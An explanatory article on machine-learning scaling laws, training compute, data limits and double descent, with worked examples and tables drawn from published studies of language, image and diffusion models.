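# Scaling laws and double descent: what very large AI models cost in compute, energy and carbon

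## How do model size, data and compute determine how well a model performs?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The model's size is the number of parameters it has. During training, a computer compares the model's output with examples, slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, have billions of parameters. Developers have kept making them larger because larger models have generally predicted better.

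Scaling laws are formulas that researchers use to predict a model's error from its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. The formulas also show how many more resources it takes to reduce that error, and the amounts are large enough to have started an argument about whether very large models are worth building. People in this argument often conflate three claims: that larger models generalise better, that they waste most of their parameters, and that training them does serious environmental harm. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, but all three depend on how error changes with model size and data.

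### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

Training error measures how badly a model does on the examples it was trained on, while test error measures how badly it does on new examples, which is what users care about. A small curve-fitting exercise shows how the two can differ.

Suppose a quantity follows the curve y = x², and someone measures it at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with an instrument that is always off by half a unit, up or down. The readings are 4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Not knowing the true curve, the person fits a straight line, then a parabola, then curves with more parameters. The test compares each fitted curve with the true one at four new points, x = −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. All errors are mean squared errors.

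| Fitted curve | Parameters | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 2.62 | 1.74 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

As a model gains parameters, its training error keeps falling, while its test error falls and then rises, tracing a U. The straight line has too few parameters to follow the curve in the data. The quartic has five, one for each reading, so it passes through every reading exactly and fits the instrument errors too. Between the readings it strays from the true curve, and at x = 0.5 it gives 0.95 instead of 0.25. Fitting the chance errors in the training data in this way is called overfitting.

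Statisticians explain the U as a trade-off between bias and variance. Imagine taking the five readings afresh many times and fitting a curve each time. Bias is the gap between the average of those fitted curves and the truth. Variance is how much the curves scatter around their own average. For squared error, the expected test error at any point splits exactly:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

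The noise term is the randomness in a new reading, which no curve can remove. It was zero in the test above because that test used true values. Adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance, and the best model is the one with the smallest sum.

Classical statistical theory assumed few features and many observations (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026, *High-Dimensional Statistics*). Modern networks often have more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly. In many experiments, test error falls a second time as networks grow past the size needed for an exact fit, a pattern known as double descent.

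Larger models can still overfit when data is limited, though. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with repeated passes over a deliberately small dataset of 200 million tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and predicts. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on unseen text than the one with 600 million, even after tuning the number of passes for each size. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, fixed this, and loss then fell steadily as model size increased.

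### Counting the compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training or running a model takes. For language models a rule of thumb gives it to within about 10%:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out where the six comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much again, another four.

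The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, and it applies to dense models, in which every parameter acts on every token. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared the estimate with a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 1% lower and 10% higher than the estimate.

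Their own largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Running a trained model needs only the forward step, which takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. For Chinchilla, that is 140 billion operations for each token it processes or generates.

### A formula for the loss

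Loss is the usual measure of a language model's error. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or 13.5%. Small differences in loss matter more than they appear to.

Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss as a sum of three terms:

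L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the lowest possible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and finding the values that best fit the results.

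*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants in the loss formula. With these values, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, made up of 1.82 for the floor, 0.081 for limited size and 0.075 for limited data. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 13.9%. The best possible predictor would give it 16.2%, which is the limit on what more parameters and more text could achieve.

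The formula also shows why increasing model size alone improves performance only up to a limit, since with D fixed, the data penalty stays the same however large N becomes. The formula doesn't include overfitting because it describes models trained on each token about once, so nearly all training text is new to them.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues first studied how to divide the budget. They found that loss followed smooth power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that most new compute should go into model size, with the best size growing as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is compute. For a tenfold increase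 in budget, they advised a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens.

The field followed them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, or about one per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and, unlike Kaplan and colleagues, found by three methods that size and data should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter adjustment and is normally lowered towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. Partway through a long schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there, so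 short training looked less effective than it is. Kaplan's models were also mostly small, many below 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly with scale.

Chinchilla was trained to test this, using about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training tokens. It did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. This is only one pair of models at large scale, and they also differed in their optimiser, the routine that adjusts the parameters. Still, the MMLU margin is large given that the re-fitted formula predicts a difference in loss of only 0.026.

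The practical result was a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which remains the reference point. With D = 20N, the compute estimate becomes C ≈ 120N², so doubling a model's size quadruples the compute needed to train it.

### Why developers train small models for longer

Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. But a model also uses compute every time it answers a request, in proportion to its number of parameters. A developer who plans to run a model for months or years may therefore do better to train a smaller one on more than twenty tokens per parameter.

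According to the loss formula with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, each model in this table reaches the same loss as Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token when running (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7.0 × 10^10 |
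| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^10 |

Halving the model raises the training bill by 30% and halves the cost of every later request. The extra training pays for itself once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users. Halving it again is much dearer: training now takes over five times the original compute, and the model has to process some 24 trillion tokens before it beats the 70-billion-parameter version. Below about 11 billion parameters the size penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's whole shortfall, and no quantity of text closes the gap. (The last row reaches far beyond the runs behind the fit, which stopped at 500 billion tokens, so it is a rough guide at best.)

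Models meant to be cheap to run are now trained on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to Kim and colleagues. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained their experimental models on more than ten and more than twenty times the Chinchilla amount of text. They called this prevailing practice, also because it makes models cheaper to run.

### What the next improvement costs

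Go back to the developer who divides each training budget in the best way. Minimising the loss formula subject to C = 6ND makes N grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Put these back into the formula, and the size penalty and the data penalty both shrink at the same rate. The reducible loss, meaning the part above the floor, then follows

L − E ∝ C^(−k), with k = ab/(a+b)

To halve it, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/k). The answer depends on whose exponents go in.

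| Fit | a | b | E | k | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 | 0.154 | 91 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 1.6934 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 1.8172 | 0.178 | 49 times |

So compute would have to increase roughly ninety-fold with the published exponents, or fifty-fold with the re-fitted ones. Starting from Chinchilla, the fifty-fold increase would raise the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 13.9% to 15.0%.

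The two fits describe much the same experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the printed formula matched them poorly. Most of the mismatch came from rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest arose because the fitting software stopped before it reached the best values, as the original team has since confirmed. The published error range was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The printed formula also recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The corrected constants bring the ratio back to about 20, so the re-fit supports Chinchilla's practical advice but changes the estimate of how much compute a given improvement requires.

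The compute multiple is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. In this range, a 1% change in k shifts the multiple by about 4% in the opposite direction, and k rises by 16% between the two fits. The re-fit is itself uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give each fitted exponent a standard error of 0.02. Lowering both exponents by that much increases the compute multiple from 49-fold to 61-fold, while raising both reduces it to 40-fold.

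Comparing the two headline figures is also a little misleading, because the fits disagree about the floor. A floor of 1.69 leaves more reducible loss to halve than a floor of 1.82. For a fixed improvement, say 0.05 off the best loss attainable on Chinchilla's budget, the original constants imply about five times the compute and the re-fit nearly nine, so the re-fit requires more compute here even though it requires less to halve the reducible loss. "Ninety times" and "fifty times" are best taken as evidence that returns diminish steeply, not as estimates for a particular model.

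Recent work suggests that the uncertainty extends well beyond one faulty fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard fitting procedure on four published sets of training results. They then searched for other constants that matched the same results at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The standard and alternative fits implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 14 to 146 for the same loss. Some of that spread arose because the procedure missed the best fit, by up to 180%. But in a synthetic example where both fits were provably within 1% of the best possible, the implied compute still differed 75-fold. A forecast that far beyond the largest training run deserves little trust if it comes from a single fitted curve and is quoted without a range.

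Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, small defects in training can waste a lot of compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) replaced a tenth of the training tokens with repeated documents. At the most harmful number of repeats, the loss rose by only 2 to 4%, but this was equivalent to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute. With their fitted exponent for compute, 0.317, halving the reducible loss would take only about nine times the compute. They fitted that exponent to six models of at most 344 million parameters, all trained on one data set, and they treat the resulting compute figures as point estimates.

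### Compute is outgrowing text

Developers have been making compute increases this large. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a fifty-fold increase takes about two and a half years and a ninety-fold one under three. Training costs have risen more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because chips improve, so those same increases would cost roughly 20 and 33 times as much.

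Diminishing returns in loss have not visibly stalled progress in capability. The top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The scaling laws above cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and do not account for what developers add afterwards.

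It is less clear whether fivefold growth can last. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The leading laboratories have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's supply, and Epoch AI points out that their growth could slow once that share stops rising.

Text is a tighter limit. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, increasing compute fivefold each year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. In *Will we run out of data?*, whose later revision uses 2024 figures, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) found that training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. They estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of text, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion, and that it grows by between 0 and 10% a year. Kim and colleagues use a growth rate of 3%. Epoch AI estimates that training the model Grok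 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 850 times Chinchilla's training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with that much compute would need 41 trillion tokens, and a smaller model trained for longer would need more.

Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to reach the size of the usable stock of text around 2028, and Epoch AI gives 2026 to 2032 as the 80% interval. Chudnovsky and colleagues think this has already happened for the high-quality public collections that frontier developers prefer, a narrower category than all public text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that the available text is about a tenth of what a future generation of models would need, assuming they use a hundred times the compute and require ten times the data.

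Developers who run short of text can train on the same text several times. Earlier experiments cited by Chudnovsky and colleagues found that repeating a whole collection up to about four times does little harm to performance, but the benefit fades after that. The loss formula also becomes less accurate with more repetition. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that the penalty for scarce data is the same for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, with repeated passes allowed. They found that the penalty grew with model size. When fresh text is scarce, overfitting, which the formula leaves out, matters again.

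## What is double descent, and where has it been observed?

In the curve-fitting example above, test error was still rising at the quartic, which had just enough parameters to pass through all five readings. With six parameters, or a thousand, infinitely many curves pass through all five, and the fitting method determines which one we get. For many kinds of model, test error falls again in this range, and this second fall gives double descent its name.

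In double descent, a graph of test error against model size has three regions. On the left, the model has too few parameters to fit its training data, and test error follows the classical U-shaped curve. The middle region is around the interpolation threshold, where the model can first fit its training data with almost no error. Test error peaks around there because the model has, in effect, only one way to fit all the data, including the noise. On the right, the model is overparameterised, meaning it has more than enough parameters for an exact fit. Training error stays near zero while test error falls a second time, in many experiments to below the bottom of the U.

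In *Deep Double Descent*, a blog post about their paper of the same name, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues illustrate this by fitting polynomials to noisy samples from a cubic curve. The polynomial with just enough parameters to hit every sample again did badly. They then fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 using gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks. This curve also hit every sample, but it stayed close to the true cubic between them. A reader pointed out that the result depended on how they had scaled the polynomial's terms. With a different scaling, the high-degree curve was fairly smooth but had narrow spikes. It overfitted, though less badly than the curve with just enough parameters. So extra parameters help only if the fitting method produces a sensible curve out of the many that hit every sample.

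### Thirty years of "peaking"

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the curve "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked it. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to the journal that had published the paper, that earlier researchers had not overlooked it.

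Loog and colleagues trace double descent back to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues saw the peak in error in an experiment with artificial data. Vallet's team used minimum-norm linear regression, which chooses the solution with the smallest parameters when several fit equally well. They varied the number of training examples, n, and kept the number of parameters, N, fixed. Physicists studying learning often plotted error against the ratio n/N, and the peak occurs where this ratio is 1. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical result, showing that in certain very large models, error falls as soon as the ratio moves away from 1. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look much like those of Belkin and colleagues.

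Other accounts assign credit a little differently. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trace the essential structure to a 1989 paper by Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson, and *What causes the test error?* (2020) lists eight early works from 1989 to 1998. The older literature called the effect "peaking", a term that *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) still uses. It also contained exceptions. In Duin's experiments, support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, improved steadily without a peak.

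Belkin and colleagues thought the curve was easy to miss, for three reasons. Classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features, so they never saw what happened as the number of features grew. Those who used more flexible models nearly always added regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting noise and flattens the peak. In neural networks the peak is also narrow, so someone who tries only a few model sizes can miss it.

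### Random features, small networks and trees

The new paper covered far more kinds of model than the old work on linear classifiers. Its clearest case uses random features, where the computer passes each input through N fixed random functions and then fits a linear model to their outputs. With 10,000 handwritten digits as training data, test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the mathematical limit of infinitely many features. The same shape appeared on two image datasets, one speech dataset and one set of newsgroup posts.

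Belkin and colleagues also trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Each network produced ten outputs per digit, one for each class, so an exact fit needed about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters. The peak appeared at that size, which corresponds to about 50 hidden units. By the same count, fitting ImageNet, a collection of a million images in a thousand classes, would take about a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks had fewer, so they thought the classical U described those networks better.

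The evidence for double descent is weaker in their third group of models, decision trees. A single tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so Belkin and colleagues added parameters beyond that point by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated the experiment in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, varying the size and number of trees separately. The error followed an ordinary U-shaped curve or fell steadily as the trees grew, and it always fell as trees were added. The peak appeared exactly where the original experiment had switched from growing trees to adding them, and switching earlier moved or removed it. Curth and colleagues found the same in boosting, another method that combines trees.

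This is a convincing objection to the tree results. The objection is subtler for random features, where there is only one number to increase, but Curth and colleagues show that features beyond the 10,000th improve the components used in the fit without adding to their number. When they replaced the raw parameter count with a measure of how many parameters the model effectively uses on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped again. They deliberately left out deep networks, so the case for double descent in those networks rests on other experiments.

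### Deep networks

The main experiments are in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, the paper behind the polynomial example. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They varied its width from a few filters per layer up to the standard size. Before training, they gave 15% of the pictures a random wrong label, known as label noise, and kept those labels fixed. Each network trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data, far longer than usual. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the point where training error approached zero, and fell again.

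A single curve of this kind could be a coincidence, but the peak also moved when the threshold did. More label noise, more training examples, and random cropping and flipping of the pictures all make the data harder to memorise, so a network has to be larger to reach zero training error. Each of these changes shifted the peak towards larger networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested transformers, the type of network that language models use, on translation. One data set had 160,000 German sentences with English translations, and the other had 200,000 English sentences with French translations. Test loss again peaked at intermediate model sizes, this time without added noise. These results are poor evidence about large language models, because the models in the study were trained on small data sets many times over, while most large language models are trained on nearly all their text about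 once.

How much of the effect depends on deliberately wrong labels? OpenAI, where some of the work took place, says in its summary that the peak without them is "smaller and easy to miss". The paper's appendix allows a more exact answer. These are the cases with no added label noise:

| Data | Network | Peak as size grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | No, a plateau | No |
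| CIFAR-10 | 5-layer network, SGD optimiser | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered pictures | 5-layer network, Adam optimiser | Yes | Not tested |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | ResNet18 | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered pictures | 5-layer network, SGD optimiser | Yes | No |
| German to English | Transformer | Yes | No |
| English to French | Transformer | Yes | No |

Test error can therefore peak as model size grows even on clean data, mostly on the harder tasks. In these experiments, it peaked over training time only with added label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for data that the model is badly suited to. They argue that wrong labels produced by a hidden but fixed rule would cause the same peak, even though a perfect predictor could learn the rule. That seems right, but it is a thought experiment that they did not test.

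### Effective model complexity

Parameter count cannot be the whole explanation if more noise or a different optimiser moves the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define a quantity that belongs to the whole training procedure T, including the network, the optimiser and the length of training. For data from a source D and a small tolerance ε,

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T's average training error on n examples from D is at most ε

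If a training procedure can fit at most 30,000 pictures almost perfectly, its effective model complexity (EMC) is 30,000. It is overparameterised on a training set of 5,000 pictures and underparameterised on one of 200,000, although the network has the same number of parameters in both cases.

They hypothesize that the effect of raising EMC depends on how it compares with the actual number of training examples, n. If EMC is sufficiently smaller or larger than n, any change that raises it will lower test error. If the two are about equal, such a change may lower or raise test error. The rising side of the U lies in this critical range.

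"Deep Double Descent" acknowledges that this hypothesis is informal. It offers no principled way to choose ε and uses 0.1 as a rule of thumb. It also can't specify what "sufficiently" means, and the width of the critical range depends on the data and the training procedure in ways that are not fully understood. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since anyone who finds test error rising unexpectedly can say that the model was still in the critical range. The hypothesis did, however, lead the researchers to examine two variables other than model size.

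### Longer training and more data

Longer training raises EMC, because a network that has had more time can fit more examples. A large network should therefore pass through all three regions in a single run. In large ResNet18 networks trained with 20% label noise, test error did fall, rise and fall again as training went on. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent, and use "model-wise" for the version that depends on network size. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so they did best if training stopped early. In the smallest networks, test error kept falling.

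Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained simple networks of three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, and tracked learning on the correctly and wrongly labelled pictures separately. For the first 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only the correct labels. It then learned the wrong ones too, until about epoch 7,000, and test loss rose. After that, test loss fell again even though the network had fitted the wrong labels well. The two smaller networks had no second descent, even after training for ten times as many epochs. They eventually fitted the wrong labels just as closely, so memorising wrong labels is not enough to bring test loss down again.

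In the third form, sample-wise double descent, more training data can make a model worse. Adding examples lowers the overall curve of test error against model size, but it also moves the peak toward larger models, because fitting more data takes a larger model. A mid-sized model that was past the peak can therefore end up at it. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation transformers on 4,000 and on 18,000 examples, and for some model sizes, training on 18,000 gave the higher test loss. In other cases the two effects cancelled out. Over a range of widths, five-layer image networks did not improve when trained on four times as many images.

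The same thing happens in plain linear regression, where it is possible to calculate it. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives formulas for a model with d parameters and n examples. If the true parameter vector has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the excess error (the part above the unavoidable noise) is approximately

(1 − n/d) + σ² × n/(d − n) for n < d, and σ² × d/(n − d) for n > d

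The table uses d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1. The last column shows results with a penalty on large parameters, set to the best possible strength.

| Training examples | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 900 | 0.190 | 0.155 |
| 990 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | unbounded | 0.095 |
| 1,100 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Without the penalty, going from 900 to 990 examples makes the error five times as large. With it, every additional example helps.

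### What hides the peak

The steady improvement in the last column reflects a general result. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that for linear regression on data spread equally in all directions, error never rises as examples are added if the penalty is tuned optimally. They proved a similar result for model size in a related setting. In experiments, tuning the penalty also removed or reduced the peak in random-feature models and image networks. They also constructed a data set on which adding examples increases error even with the best penalty. But they observe that double descent occurs largely in models with too little regularisation or none.

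Early stopping has much the same effect. If training ends when test error is at its lowest, the network usually does not reach zero training error, and the peak does not form. *Deep Double Descent* reports one exception, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without label noise, where test error still peaked as model size increased, even with optimal early stopping. The paper found no case where more data hurt under optimal early stopping.

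Averaging the predictions of several networks also reduces the peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, reproduced the peak with five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and compared single networks with an average over eight runs of a noisier training method. The average had no pronounced peak. The difference was largest when they made every training label random. The best possible prediction was then a 10% probability for each of the ten classes, which gives a loss of 2.303. The averaged predictions achieved exactly that loss near the threshold. Single networks had a mean loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the right label a typical probability of about 0.02%, because they made confident predictions based on patterns that did not exist.

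The benefit of larger models does not depend on a second descent. Someone who trains without regularisation and picks a size near the threshold will get poor results, and can improve them by making the model larger. But good regularisation often removes the peak, and larger models then perform as well as smaller ones or better.

### Diffusion models and "malign" overfitting

A second descent also doesn't guarantee that the largest model is the best. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found a case where error fell a second time but remained higher than that of a smaller model. Diffusion models generate images, sound and video. To train one, a developer adds random noise to a picture and has the model estimate that noise, so that it can later turn pure noise into a picture step by step. The developer uses each picture many times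 with different noise, so n pictures with m noise patterns each make n × m training examples.

The team trained image networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces, using a fixed number of noise patterns per picture. They also solved a simplified random-feature model mathematically. Both showed double descent, with the peak much further to the right than usual. In the simplified model its position grows in proportion to n × m, whereas in ordinary regression it depends on n alone. For the image networks, the peak was roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of pixels in all the noisy pictures together. With 2,048 pictures of 1,024 pixels and 8 noise patterns each, that is about 17 million parameters. Real training runs use some 2,000 patterns per picture, and the same count would then give about 4 billion. (The authors do not expect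 this count to hold in general.)

Test loss starts to rise long before the peak. In the simplified model, the size at which it starts to rise depends only on the number of pictures. After the peak, test loss falls but levels off above its first minimum.

This has been called malign overfitting, in contrast to "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well. In both kinds, training favours the better-behaved solutions among those that fit. For a diffusion model, however, the denoiser that best fits the training set leads back to the training pictures themselves. A larger model can get closer to that denoiser, so it copies its training pictures when it should be producing new ones. The variance falls after the peak, as it does in ordinary regression, while the bias keeps growing until it levels off.

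Regularisation affects double descent here as well. When the team stopped training at the lowest test loss, the peak and the plateau disappeared, and loss fell steadily as the networks grew. A large network stopped early did better than every small one trained to the end. A separate measure of image quality still had a peak, which the team suspects would disappear if they used that measure to choose the stopping point. The experiments used a single collection of faces and much smaller networks than commercial ones, and real training draws fresh noise at every step. If the result carries over, practical diffusion models are in the size range where test loss rises towards the peak, and a developer who makes one larger has to take care to stop training in time.

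## Why does test error peak when a model can only just fit its data?

Test error peaks in linear regression as it does in the neural networks above, and the algebra is simple enough to show why. A linear model multiplies each of p features by a parameter and adds up the results. The training data are n samples, each with p feature values and a noisy outcome. Least squares, the standard method, chooses the parameters that minimize the squared error on those samples.

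As in the curve-fitting example, when there are as many parameters as samples, only one set of parameter values fits every outcome perfectly. With more parameters, infinitely many sets do, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the set with the smallest sum of squared values.

### Two samples, then a third feature

Suppose the true parameters are 1 and 1, and the two samples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The correct outcomes are 2 and 2.1, but they are measured as 2.1 and 2.0. The only parameters that fit both measurements are 3.1 and −1, so measurement errors of 0.1 have become parameter errors of about 2. This happens because the samples are nearly identical, and fitting even a small error in the gap between their outcomes takes a large change in the parameters. For a new sample with features (1, 0), the model predicts 3.1 when the right answer is 1.

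Now add a third feature that has no real effect on the outcome, with value 1 in the first sample and −1 in the second. The minimum-norm solution becomes 0.98, 1.02 and 0.10. It still passes exactly through both wrong readings, yet the parameters are almost right. The third feature differs so much between the samples that a small parameter on it absorbs the disagreement. (A third feature with the same value in both samples would have left the second parameter at −1.)

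Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution even when training doesn't explicitly minimise the norm, if all parameters start at zero and the steps are small enough. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give a short proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Each step adds multiples of the samples' feature vectors to the parameters, so the parameters always remain a combination of those vectors. The only exact fit of that form is the minimum-norm solution.

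### Dividing by small numbers

The data matrix is the table with one row per sample and one column per feature. A singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions, each with a stretching factor s, its singular value. To get from outcomes back to parameters, least squares divides by s in each direction, and this divides the noise by s as well. If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error that it causes in the parameters is

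noise error = σ² × (1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

where the sum runs over the non-zero singular values. In the example, the smaller singular value was 0.049 with two features, so least squares multiplied the noise in that direction by about 20. The third feature raised it to 1.41.

The smallest non-zero singular value of a large n-by-p matrix of independent random entries with variance 1 is roughly the difference between √n and √p, so it approaches zero as p approaches n from either side. Below the threshold p = n, each new feature adds another direction that must be estimated from the data. Above it, the number of directions stays at n, and further features can only increase their singular values.

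Hastie and colleagues give the resulting test error when n and p are both large. The simplest case is isotropic data, where the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let g = p/n, and let r² be the sum of the squared true parameters, which measures the strength of the signal. The excess error is

σ² × g/(1 − g) for g < 1

r² × (1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) for g > 1

These are the formulas behind the earlier table on adding training examples, with the model size now varying instead. For 100 samples, σ² = 1 and r² = 5 they give:

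| Parameters | Smallest singular value, roughly | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 181 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 5. Models with about 83 to 125 parameters do worse.

Past the threshold, the noise error falls because the model can fit the same outcomes with more parameters, each of them smaller. But spreading the fit this way also loses part of the signal. A minimum-norm solution is a combination of the 100 samples' feature vectors, so it can capture only 100 of the p directions in which the true parameters might lie. With 1,000 parameters, it misses nine tenths of the signal.

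In the second fall, error reaches a low of 3.5 at 181 parameters, then climbs back towards 5. It never gets near the error of the small models, which is 1.0 with 50 parameters and 0.1 with ten. This holds for every signal strength in the isotropic model. If the signal is no stronger than the noise, error past the threshold never even drops below the error from always predicting zero.

The comparison favours small models, though, because the formulas assume that a model of any size already has all the features that matter, so a larger model has no useful features that a smaller one lacks. This is also why error on the left side of the curve rises from zero instead of falling at first.

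### When the larger model wins

Suppose instead that the outcome depends on 200 uncorrelated features of equal importance, and a model with p parameters can use only p of them. The third column below shows the results of Hastie and colleagues' formula for hidden features, again for 100 samples, σ² = 1 and r² = 5. The last column shows the results with the best possible penalty on large parameters.

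| Parameters | Signal in hidden features | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.75 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 3.75 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 90 | 2.75 | 36.5 | 4.3 |
| 110 | 2.25 | 35.0 | 4.1 |
| 150 | 1.25 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

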